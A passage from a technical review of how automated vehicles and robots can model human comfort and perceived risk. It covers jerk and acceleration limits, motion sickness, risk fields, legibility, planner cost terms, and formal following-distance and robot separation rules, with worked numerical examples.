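A push that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds with a jerk of 8 m/s³ but only 0.46 seconds with a jerk of 15 m/s³. Some participants said the sharpest pushes were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick.

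Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, found something similar when participants had their eyes open. In a moving simulator, 24 drivers rode along a copy of a six-mile British road under three automated driving styles and rated each of 24 stretches from −5 to +5. Comfort ratings rose with peak forward-and-back jerk and fell with sideways acceleration, which had the largest effect of any quantity measured. Both experiments are evidence against treating jerk as bad in itself, whatever its duration, but neither included an emergency stop, so they don't show that violent jolts are harmless.

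Older published limits differ widely. De Winkel and colleagues review several, including those from Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport, Förstberg's 2000 study of Swedish trains and ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control.

| Source | Motion | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoberock | Speeding up and braking | 1.08–1.47 m/s² probably acceptable | Above 2.94 m/s³ probably unacceptable |
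| Förstberg | Sideways, on trains | 1.18 m/s² at the 50% comfort threshold | 0.6 m/s³ at the 50% comfort threshold |
| ISO 22179 | Cruise control, depending on speed | At most 2–4 m/s², or 3.5–5 m/s² in braking | At most 2.5–5 m/s³ in braking |
| de Winkel and colleagues | Single pushes | "So-so" up to 1.23 m/s² forwards, 0.98 m/s² sideways | No upper limit found |

The acceleration figures from the experiments and the survey are fairly close. The cruise-control standard sets much looser limits and gives no experimental basis for them. The jerk figures differ by a factor of about eight, partly because researchers smooth their recordings differently before computing jerk. Förstberg obtained a comfort threshold of 1.18 m/s³ with one filter and 0.42 or 0.6 m/s³ with another. An engineer who takes a jerk limit from the literature also needs to use the filter it was derived with, because the filter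 affects the measured jerk.

### Motion sickness

A ride can stay within every limit above and still make people ill. Motion sickness comes from slow, repeated acceleration, roughly between 0.1 and 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every 2 to 10 seconds. Stop-and-go traffic and winding roads produce this motion. A planner that replaces short, firm corrections with long, gentle swings could therefore improve its comfort score in a brief test but make passengers sick over an hour.

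The usual measure of motion sickness is a dose that builds up over the journey. To calculate it, ISO 2631-1, the international standard on whole-body vibration, weights acceleration towards the frequencies that cause sickness, squares it, integrates it over time and takes the square root. The standard estimates the percentage of people who will vomit as about a third of that dose. An hour of vertical motion at a weighted 0.5 m/s² gives a dose of $0.5 \times \sqrt{3600} = 30$, so about 10% of passengers would be expected to vomit.

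That formula describes vertical motion, such as a ship's, and predicts an outcome that few car passengers reach. Diels, Ye and colleagues, in *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles*, point out that milder sickness matters more in a car and may depend differently on frequency and acceleration. The existing models also leave out vision, the passenger's ability to anticipate the motion, the direction they face and how far they recline. Automated cars are meant to let passengers read in a reclined seat, but the published limits give little guidance for that case.

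### How close, and how soon

People also respond to the space around a vehicle, which drivers usually judge in time as well as distance. *Time headway* is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by one's own speed. It can be short even when time to collision is long. If two cars both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 15 m between them, the headway is half a second, but the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. If the front car then brakes to a stop, and the second driver brakes equally hard one second later, the second car needs a gap of 30 m to avoid a collision and has only 15 m. An objective that counts only time to collision would not penalize this tailgating.

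In a review of road studies that accompanies the model described below, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink report that drivers keep a nearly constant time headway at speeds above about 10 m/s, whatever the speed of the car in front. Their preferred distance therefore grows in proportion to speed, so a fixed clearance in metres would match their habits at only one speed.

Felt risk also changes during an encounter. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short videos of motorway encounters, such as another car merging and then braking hard, and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment of each. The researchers used the 141,628 ratings to reconstruct how felt risk rose and fell during each encounter, assuming that it rose quickly and recovered more slowly around each scripted manoeuvre. They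 checked the method against 25 people who had reported their feelings continuously in a simulator. The average error over nine encounters was 0.29 on a ten-point scale, although all nine were of the same type.

Two clips with the same peak rating could differ considerably in how long the unease lasted. A cost term that looks only at the closest moment would score a brief close pass the same as a long stretch beside a lorry. He and colleagues also found that signs of conflict with the other car predicted felt risk better while that risk was rising, and signs of stable motion became more important while it was falling. A single fixed weight on each cue can't reproduce that shift. The viewers sat at home and felt no forces, so their ratings isolate the effect of what people see.

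Designers of mobile robots often start from the distances people keep from each other. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward Hall put the boundary between personal and social distance at about 1.2 m, based on middle-class Americans. In an early robot experiment, Butler and Agah (2001) found that people accepted a slow approach but grew uncomfortable when the robot approached at about 1 m/s, which is slower than a normal walk. A clearance of 1.2 m is therefore a reasonable first guess for the delivery robot in the corridor, but the right clearance depends on the robot's speed and on who uses the corridor.

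### The driver's risk field

A single calculation can produce several of these responses. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, start from an older theory that perceived risk is the subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. They turn this into a map of the road ahead, called the driver's risk field, with high values where the driver thinks the car could soon be.

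The calculation begins with the path the car would follow if the driver held the steering still. Let $s$ be the distance along that path, $v$ the speed and $t_{la}$ the number of seconds the driver looks ahead. The height of the field on the path is

$$a(s) = p\,(s - v\,t_{la})^2$$

where $p$ sets its steepness. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at the look-ahead distance $v\,t_{la}$. It also spreads sideways in a bell curve, because neither steering nor perception is exact. At a sideways distance $y$ from the path its value is

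$$z = a(s)\,e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = (m + k\,|\delta|)\,s + c$$

The width $\sigma$ grows with distance and with the steering angle $\delta$, while $m$, $k$ and $c$ are constants. Kolekar and colleagues use different values of $k$ for the inside and outside of a bend, which makes the simulated driver cut corners as people do.

The second input is a map of consequences. Each object gets a number for how bad it would be to end up there, so a parked car gets a higher number than grass. Multiplying the two maps point by point and adding up the results gives the perceived risk.

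Suppose a car passes a single small obstacle 15 m ahead, with a look-ahead time of 3 seconds and a field width $\sigma$ of 0.9 m at that distance. These constants are invented for illustration. Risk is in units of $p$ times the obstacle's consequence.

| Speed | Sideways distance | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.5 m | 56 |
| 15 m/s | 1.5 m | 224 |
| 15 m/s | 2.0 m | 76 |
| 13.5 m/s | 2.0 m | 55 |

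Driving 50% faster quadruples the risk, and an extra half metre of room cuts it by about two thirds. If this driver tolerates a risk of 60, they can pass at 10 m/s without steering away, or at 13.5 m/s if they move over by half a metre.

Unlike an ordinary planner, the simulated driver in Kolekar and colleagues' model tolerates some risk rather than minimising it. It aims for a desired speed and corrects only when the risk exceeds a personal threshold, so it drifts within its lane instead of tracking the centre line.

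The model's constants came from one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track 20 times, ten normally and ten at a faster pace. The model was then compared with published studies of human drivers in seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars, car-following and oncoming traffic. It slowed for tighter bends, moved away from parked cars and kept a nearly constant headway, as people do. The comparison was only of trends, though, and the model's headways were longer than the average driver's.

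The model also fails in some situations. After overtaking, the simulated car moved back towards its lane only far enough to bring the risk below the threshold, much as the corridor robot stayed close to its 0.3 m limit. At a junction it would speed up, because the model treats open tarmac as safe and doesn't account for traffic that might appear. The field also extends only forwards, so a motorcyclist approaching from behind adds no risk. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding costs for junctions and extending the field to all sides. The model was also validated against how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven.

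### Predictable and legible motion

De Winkel's participants disliked not knowing what came next, and passengers respond well to being told. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* describes earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues, in which displaying an automated wheelchair's planned movements lowered passengers' stress on physiological measures without changing the motion itself.

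People outside the vehicle can usually judge it only by its motion. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and confidently.

They model an observer who expects the robot to be efficient. If the robot has gone from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's belief in a goal $G$ is

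$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto P(G)\,e^{-[\,C(S \to Q)\, +\, C^*(Q \to G)\, -\, C^*(S \to G)\,]}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the motion so far and $C^*$ is the cost of the lowest-cost route between two points. The bracketed term measures the detour the robot would have made if $G$ were its goal, and a larger detour makes $G$ less plausible. A trajectory's legibility is the observer's belief in the true goal averaged over the motion, with more weight on early moments.

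For example, a robot might face a wall 10 m away with two doors, one 2 m to the left of centre and one 2 m to the right. Its goal is the right-hand door, and cost is path length in metres. The shortest path is a straight line of 10.20 m. When the robot is 4 m closer to the wall on this path, it has moved only 0.8 m to the right, and the formula gives an observer 62% confidence that it is heading for the right-hand door. If the robot instead moves 2 m to the right over those first 4 m and then drives straight ahead, the confidence at the same distance from the wall is 77%. This route is 27 cm longer, so a planner that minimises length will never choose it.

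By this measure, a robot could keep becoming more legible by swinging further to the right, until it no longer seemed to be heading for a door. The formula also assumes that the observer knows the possible goals, but a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the right-hand door would only see the robot veer off.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports comments from drivers who had encountered an automated car while merging. One complained that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt changes in speed. Of the 13 who described their response, five said they took the initiative and seven said they drove more conservatively. An indecisive car can therefore slow the traffic around it even if it never comes close to anyone.

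### Do people want a car that drives like them?

If people found their own driving comfortable, engineers could simply record it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption with 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24. In a first session each participant drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a second session they came back as passengers and sat through four driving styles on each of four tasks:

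- their own driving from the first session;
- another participant's driving;
- an aggressive style;
- a defensive style.

In the study by Basu and colleagues, participants did not know that one of the driving styles was their own. People in a pilot study had recognised their own mistakes, so the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the jitter from the simulator's sensitive steering. After each task, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

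The researchers computed a defensiveness score for each driving style from measurements such as the distance to the car in front, the headway during lane changes and the speed in turns. Participants preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own ($p = 0.012$). Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task.

Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of their preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. Between 46% and 67% failed to identify their actual driving, and the style they thought was theirs correlated modestly with their real one, at 0.40.

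The preference for caution was significant on only two tasks. In one, drivers changed lanes around a slow car while another car approached quickly from behind, then merged back into steady traffic. In the other, they stopped at traffic lights and then turned left. In a simpler lane change, several participants had left more room than any of the other styles on offer, and on average people preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One participant said their own recording left more room than they would have.

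The statistical test behind these results pooled about 60 choices from 15 people as though they were independent, which overstates the certainty. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the aggressive style's braking. Participants also rated preference and similarity together, so they may have decided which ride they liked and then said it resembled their own driving. That would produce the same correlation even if they had no settled belief about how they drive.

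Later work has mostly complicated this picture. Peng and colleagues also had their 24 participants drive the route themselves, and measured how far each automated ride departed from that driving. Rides closer to a person's own speed, forward-and-back jerk and heading got higher comfort ratings, which seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, but rides closer to their own sideways jerk got lower ones. Overall similarity explained only 4% of the variation in comfort; adding differences between people, driving styles and road types raised this to 46%. Peng's simulation also had no other traffic, whereas the clearest preference for caution in Basu's experiment appeared in a lane change with other cars close by.

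*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) lends some support to the view that people prefer cautious driving. Its 32 participants gave continuous ratings in a simulator and reported more discomfort with a dynamic driving style than with a calm one, especially in bends and under braking. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, review studies on both sides and find the question unresolved. They also cite evidence that individual drivers consistently override their car's speed in a few particular bends but not in similar ones. If so, a single setting on a scale from defensive to aggressive may not describe a person's preferred style, and a planner that learned only that setting for each customer would miss part of what they want.

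### Passengers, other drivers, pedestrians and co-workers

Much of the disagreement about good motion comes from whether people judge it from inside or outside the car. A passenger feels the car accelerate and brake, but a pedestrian at the kerb has to see whether it is slowing. If a car approaching at 40 km/h brakes at 1 m/s², it is still doing 33 km/h two seconds later, and the pedestrian may not be sure that it is yielding. Braking at 2.5 m/s² slows it to 22 km/h in the same time, which is much easier to see, but de Winkel's passengers would call that braking terrible.

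A jolt can also be useful to drivers in other cars. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues (2023) in which a brief "nudge" of deceleration by an automated car made human drivers more willing to go ahead of it. Since short jerks seemed not to trouble the passengers in their own study, Peng and colleagues suggest using them as signals, but none of those passengers rode in a car that was signalling to another driver.

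Courteous driving can also make passengers uncomfortable. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert advised against unnecessary yielding that might confuse or unsettle passengers. Another argued that passengers' comfort also affects safety, because anxious passengers are more likely to override the system. These are expert opinions, and the second could be tested by counting overrides.

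People who work beside a robot arm share its space for hours while doing a task of their own. Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah (2015) had 20 people do an assembly-type task next to an arm that either took its usual efficient route or predicted where the person would reach and kept out of the way. With the second planner, people finished about 6% faster, kept about 15% further from the arm, and reported feeling safer and more comfortable. The most efficient route for the arm was slower for the pair, so comfort and efficiency did not conflict here the way they often do between a passenger and a pedestrian. When such groups do conflict, how an objective should weigh them depends on whose feedback to trust.

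### When feeling safe and being safe come apart

Perceived safety can be lower than actual safety, most clearly in an emergency stop. Uber's test car in Tempe could have braked at about 9 m/s², more than four times the level at which de Winkel's scale reaches its last label. A passenger would have hated that stop, but it was the one manoeuvre that might have saved the pedestrian. An objective fitted only to comfort ratings would penalise such a stop heavily, because the ratings would not include what the stop had prevented.

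Errors are harder to catch when people feel safer than they are, because people who feel safe don't complain. Kolekar and colleagues cite a finding that drivers went faster when a lane-keeping system guided the steering wheel. They suggest that the guidance reduced the drivers' uncertainty, so the drivers could speed up before the risk felt too high. If so, the higher speed would offset some of the system's safety benefit.

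Passengers in Peng and colleagues' study were more comfortable when the car turned further from the line of the road, which the researchers think may reflect a liking for cutting corners. This does no harm on an empty simulated road, but on a real country lane it can put the car nearer to oncoming traffic that the passenger hasn't seen. Schwager and colleagues describe a driver on real roads who pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two successive lower speed limits. The driver later said they had wanted the slowing to start later and be smoother. Because the system was timed to reach each new limit at the sign, starting later would have taken the car past the sign above the limit.

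The operator in Tempe had stopped watching the road, which suggests that the car's driving had given her little reason to worry. Driving that is only rarely dangerous nearly always feels safe. If a way of passing cyclists led to a collision once in 10,000 times, 9,999 of every 10,000 passengers would be rating an uneventful ride.

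## How are cost terms written and combined?

An engineer must turn force, distance and timing into formulas before a planner can account for how people feel about them. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. They found no industry standard that defines safety, comfort or progress in a form a reward could use. They also note that the objectives of ordinary planners have the same faults they found in rewards.

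### Acceleration and jerk

Comfort terms usually add up squared acceleration $a$ or squared jerk $j$ over the trajectory:

$$c_{\text{acc}} = \int_0^T a(t)^2\,dt, \qquad c_{\text{jerk}} = \int_0^T j(t)^2\,dt$$

Squaring acceleration penalizes a short, strong push more than a long, weak one. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second adds 16 to the objective, while braking at 1 m/s² for four seconds adds 4, although both slow the car by 4 m/s. Solvers also handle squared terms quickly because they vary smoothly with the trajectory.

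Penalising squared acceleration or squared jerk does not cap peak acceleration. Suppose a car has to cover 48 m from standstill to standstill in 8 seconds. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for the first half of the time and braking at the same rate for the second gives a squared-acceleration cost of 72. The motion with the lowest possible cost, 54, starts abruptly at 4.5 m/s² and ends braking just as hard. Minimising squared jerk instead, with zero acceleration at both ends, removes the abrupt start but still peaks at 4.3 m/s². De Winkel's passengers would have called all three motions terrible. Keeping the peak gentle requires a separate limit on acceleration or a longer trip.

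Squared jerk also fits those passengers' ratings poorly. For pushes with the same shape and peak acceleration, the cost is proportional to peak jerk, so a push at 15 m/s³ has nearly twice the cost of one at 8 m/s³, but higher jerk bothered only a minority of the passengers. Neither term measures motion sickness.

Many published rewards have no comfort term. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine, and warn that two others penalise hard braking in a way that could conflict with safety.

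### Clearance and time to collision

CHOMP, a trajectory optimiser that Nathan Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses a clearance penalty that starts at a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ from an obstacle. If $D$ is the distance to the obstacle's surface, negative inside it, the penalty is

$$c(D) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\varepsilon}{2} - D & \text{if } D < 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{(D-\varepsilon)^2}{2\varepsilon} & \text{if } 0 \le D \le \varepsilon \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } D > \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

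With $\varepsilon$ at 1.2 m, the penalty is 0 at 1.2 m, 0.15 at 0.6 m, 0.34 at 0.3 m and 0.6 at contact. It keeps rising inside the obstacle, so a solver that starts with a colliding trajectory still has a slope to follow out of the collision. Some robot-arm planners instead base the penalty on a learned classifier that estimates whether a position is in collision. Ravula and Ramesh (2026) explain in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* that this kind of penalty is almost flat far from an obstacle and rises steeply at its edge, which can leave the solver stuck.

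The CHOMP penalty is finite at contact, so a large enough reduction in cost elsewhere can outweigh a collision. The way the penalty is added up over the motion also affects which speed the planner favours. Suppose a robot travels 2 m past a person at a clearance of 0.3 m. If the planner adds the penalty up over time, the total is 0.45 at 1.5 m/s and 0.90 at 0.75 m/s, which rewards going faster. CHOMP multiplies the penalty by speed first, which makes both totals about 0.68, so changing speed near the person doesn't affect the total. Multiplying by speed squared would make the total for the slow pass half that for the fast one.

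Time to collision (TTC) does account for speed. A typical penalty applies only below a threshold $t_c$:

$$c_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases} 1/\text{TTC} & \text{if } \text{TTC} < t_c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 3 seconds, the cost jumps from 0 to 0.33 when the time drops below 3 seconds, so the planner tends to keep the time just above the threshold. Subtracting $1/t_c$ from the cost below the threshold removes the jump.

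A time-to-collision term does not distinguish mild collisions from severe ones. A car that is 4 m from an obstacle and closing at 2 m/s has the same time to collision as one that is 40 m away and closing at 20 m/s, but the faster car would hit with 100 times the energy. The term also misses tailgating at matched speeds, so an objective needs a headway term as well. Abouelazm and colleagues report the view that time to collision is the better measure because a short headway is not always critical. This is a reason to give headway a smaller weight, but the objective should still include it.

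Rewards often include a penalty for the collision itself. The simplest is a constant, which gives a bump in a car park the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative multiplies a constant by $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed at impact. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is then about 22 times the penalty at 2 m/s.

### Lane position and progress

A common lane term adds up the squared distance $y$ from the lane's centre, and a common progress term does the same for the gap between the car's speed $v$ and a target speed $v_{\text{ref}}$:

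$$c_{\text{lane}} = \int_0^T y(t)^2\,dt, \qquad c_{\text{prog}} = \int_0^T \big(v(t) - v_{\text{ref}}\big)^2\,dt$$

The lane term keeps the car near the lane centre on an empty road. But it penalises moving half a metre towards the kerb as much as moving half a metre towards oncoming traffic, and it penalises moving away from a parked lorry, even though human drivers do this. Removing the penalty when the lateral offset $y$ is within a band, say 30 cm either side of the centre, lets the car make such small adjustments.

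Progress is hard to define. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many rewards set the target speed from the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather. Others reward distance travelled, which also rewards a car for driving the wrong way. Using straight-line distance to the goal corrects this but penalises a car for following a road that first bends away from the goal. Measuring progress along the planned route avoids both problems.

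Knox and colleagues pointed out that a time penalty can make crashing score better than waiting. Suppose a planner loses 1 point for each second it waits and 100 points for a collision, which ends the trial. If an obstacle will block the road for two minutes, waiting loses 120 points, so the best policy is to drive into the obstacle. With a collision penalty of 1,000 points, the same problem arises once the wait exceeds about 17 minutes.

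### Expected risk, risk limits and worst cases

The terms above describe one predicted future. A planner whose prediction model gives probabilities can score danger across many futures, and three measures are commonly used.

*Expected collision risk* multiplies the probability $p_k$ of each possible collision by its harm $h_k$ and adds up the results:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_k p_k(\tau)\,h_k(\tau)$$

A *chance constraint* sets a limit $\delta$ on the probability of any collision, $P(\text{collision}) \le \delta$. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

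These measures can rank the same two plans differently. Suppose squeezing slowly past a van has a 2% chance of a scrape with a harm of 10, and overtaking it quickly has a 0.1% chance of a crash with a harm of 200.

| Measure | Squeezing past | Overtaking | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |
| Collision probability, limit 1% | 2% | 0.1% | Overtaking |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 20 | Squeezing past |

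The chance constraint permits the more serious crash because it limits the probability of collision without regard to harm. The limit must also specify the period it covers. If a car reached a limit of 0.1% in every five-second stretch of driving, and the stretches were independent, it would have a 51% chance of a collision within an hour. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) describes planners that divide one overall limit across the planning horizon. These planners need a known model of how the machine moves, and they require a lot of computation on long or complicated problems.

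CVaR gives weight to rare, severe outcomes, but only if the planner samples them. If it samples 100 possible futures for the overtaking plan, there is about a 10% chance that any of them contains the crash. In the other 90% of cases, the calculated CVaR is zero.

Syed and colleagues use the same calculation in a different way, averaging the costliest moments of one trajectory instead of the worst of many futures:

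$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_\alpha|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} \delta_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the cost at moment $t$, such as a penalty for closeness, and $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ is the set of moments with the highest costs, where $\alpha$ determines the share included. They chose this measure because long safe stretches dilute an ordinary average. If a robot spends five moments out of 100 at a cost of 8 and the rest at zero, its average is 0.4, the same as for a robot that stays at 0.4 throughout. Averaging only the five worst moments gives 8 for the first robot and 0.4 for the second. This version describes exposure during the motion and doesn't include the probability of an accident.

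### Weighted sums

The most familiar way to combine cost terms is a weighted sum. It is easy to compute and works with nearly every search method. The weights also make the trade-offs between terms explicit, for example how many seconds of delay count the same as one unit of risk.

It also has a mathematical limit that no amount of tuning removes. Suppose a planner has found three ways to deal with a van blocking half the road:

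| Trajectory | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind it | 0 | 10 |
| Edge past slowly | 6 | 6 |
| Pass at full speed | 10 | 0 |

Edging past is a reasonable compromise, with less delay than waiting and less risk than passing at full speed. If risk has weight $a$ and delay has weight $b$, neither of them negative, then waiting has a cost of $10b$, passing at full speed has a cost of $10a$, and edging past has a cost of $6a + 6b$. The smaller of $10a$ and $10b$ is at most their average, $5a + 5b$. Unless both weights are zero, this is less than $6a + 6b$, so either waiting or passing at full speed always has a lower cost than edging past.

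An engineer tuning this planner would see it wait whenever $a$ was slightly above $b$ and pass at full speed whenever $a$ was slightly below. The engineer could easily mistake the cause for a badly chosen weight. If edging past had scored (4, 4), the planner would have chosen it for any ratio of $a$ to $b$ between 2/3 and 3/2.

The limit matters most when the planner chooses between distinct manoeuvres. When a motion can vary smoothly, as when the robot passes a person in the corridor, adjusting the weights can often produce the intermediate compromises.

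Other formulas do select the middle trajectory. Squaring risk and delay before adding them gives 100 for each extreme and 72 for edging past. Scoring each trajectory by the larger of its two numbers gives 10 for each extreme and 6 for edging past, but this method needs a tie-break because it scores (6, 6) and (6, 1) equally. A third option is to minimise delay subject to a risk of no more than 7, which turns part of the objective into a constraint.

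Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the rewards they reviewed add the terms without weights, and they object that this gives safety the same weight as progress. Strictly, the weighting depends on the units, so measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres makes a shortfall count 100 times as much.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning* how the choice of terms changes a planner's behaviour. They trained a planner on CrowdNav, a set of pedestrian trajectories, first with one reward at a time and then with a weighted sum, setting the weights by trial and error.

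| Trained on | Collision rate | Success rate | Discomfort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 0.0146 | 0.4493 | 0.3445 |
| Success only | 0.0146 | 0.4987 | 0.3498 |
| Discomfort only | 0.0191 | 0.4832 | 0.2681 |
| Weighted sum | 0.0150 | 0.4931 | 0.3178 |

Training for comfort alone produced the lowest discomfort but about 30% more collisions than training to avoid collisions. The weighted sum came close to the best collision and success rates, but it achieved less than half of the reduction in discomfort that training for comfort alone did. Training for success alone matched the lowest collision rate, so the collision reward did not reduce collisions further in this case. The effect of a term's weight depends on which other terms already encourage the same behaviour.

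### A hard constraint for following another car

A hard constraint removes a quantity from the trade-off, and a regulator can read and check the rule. The engineer has to choose the rule's parameters instead of a weight for the quantity.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of such rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the observation that no car can guarantee to avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway has no escape if its neighbours swerve. They aim for a car that never *causes* one. Its minimum distance behind another car moving in the same direction is

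$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero. The formula describes a bad case step by step. The front car brakes as hard as $a_{\text{front}}$. For a response time $\rho$ the rear car does not react and may even accelerate at $a_{\text{acc}}$. It then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{own}}$ until it stops. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. Checking the gap at standstill is enough, because once the two speeds match, the front car is always the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

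For example, two cars might travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a_{\text{acc}} = 2$, $a_{\text{own}} = 4$ and $a_{\text{front}} = 8$ m/s². The parameter values are invented, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65 m |
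| Response time of 1 s | 57 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 22 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these parameters involve a compromise. Assuming that the front car can brake very hard covers more real events but makes the car behind so defensive that traffic can't flow. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. Whoever sets the parameters of the hard constraint therefore fixes the trade-off between safety and progress in advance for every situation.

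If the distance is too short, the rule also says that the car must brake at $a_{\text{own}}$ or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again. A car can always attempt this, whereas a plain minimum distance leaves a planner with no permitted trajectory once another driver has cut in.

This reduces the passenger's comfort. If a car at 20 m/s cuts in 20 m ahead, half the required distance, the car behind it has to brake at 4 m/s² for about 0.9 seconds and slows to 16.5 m/s. That braking is nearly twice the acceleration at which de Winkel's scale reaches "terrible", even though the other car may not have been about to brake.

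The rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give little protection to traffic behind the car. They consider requiring the car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, but reject this because it could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. Keeping each duty separate lets the car check each nearby vehicle in turn and follow the strictest limit. But a rule about the distance to the car in front would not have prevented the rear-end crashes that led to Zoox's recall.

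*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the RSS distances for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. The proofs depend on what other road users do. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares assuming that no driver will cut in recklessly with assuming that no comet will hit the car, because the car would not be responsible for either collision. But cut-ins are much more common, and a passenger injured in one may still judge the ride unsafe.

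Human drivers often keep less distance than such rules require. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) checked traffic recorded by Waymo against a three-second following rule and scored each driver from 0 to 1, so a two-second gap would score about 0.67. The average was 0.867, and just over half of the drivers kept the rule fully. Both figures overstate compliance among drivers who were following someone, because a driver with nobody within three seconds ahead also scored 1. The average score for keeping to speed limits was 0.967.

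Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that a car needs more than fixed rules to drive flexibly in human traffic. If the car always keeps a three-second gap, other drivers may pull into it, and the car has to drop back each time one does. But recordings of human driving show only what drivers did, so a planner can't use them to determine how much of the tailgating in them was safe.

### A hard constraint for working beside a robot

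Industrial robots use a similar rule, called *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot must slow down or stop before a person gets closer than the protective separation distance:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

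The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers the method in section 5.14.5 and puts the distance formulas in Annex L. That annex is normative, so compliance requires it. The Robot Report also describes the new edition as absorbing the specification. But ISO (2025) says on its page for part 2 that the standard "complements" ISO/TS 15066, which suggests two separate documents. A designer should therefore check which text a customer or inspector expects.

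*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* expresses the movement terms through speeds and times. If the robot reacts in time $T_r$ and then slows steadily to a stop in time $T_s$, they become

$$S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s), \qquad S_r = v_r T_r, \qquad S_s = \tfrac{1}{2}v_r T_s$$

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. The allowances are 0.20 m for $C$ and 0.05 m for position errors.

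| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Reach and position errors | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.14 m | 0.74 m |

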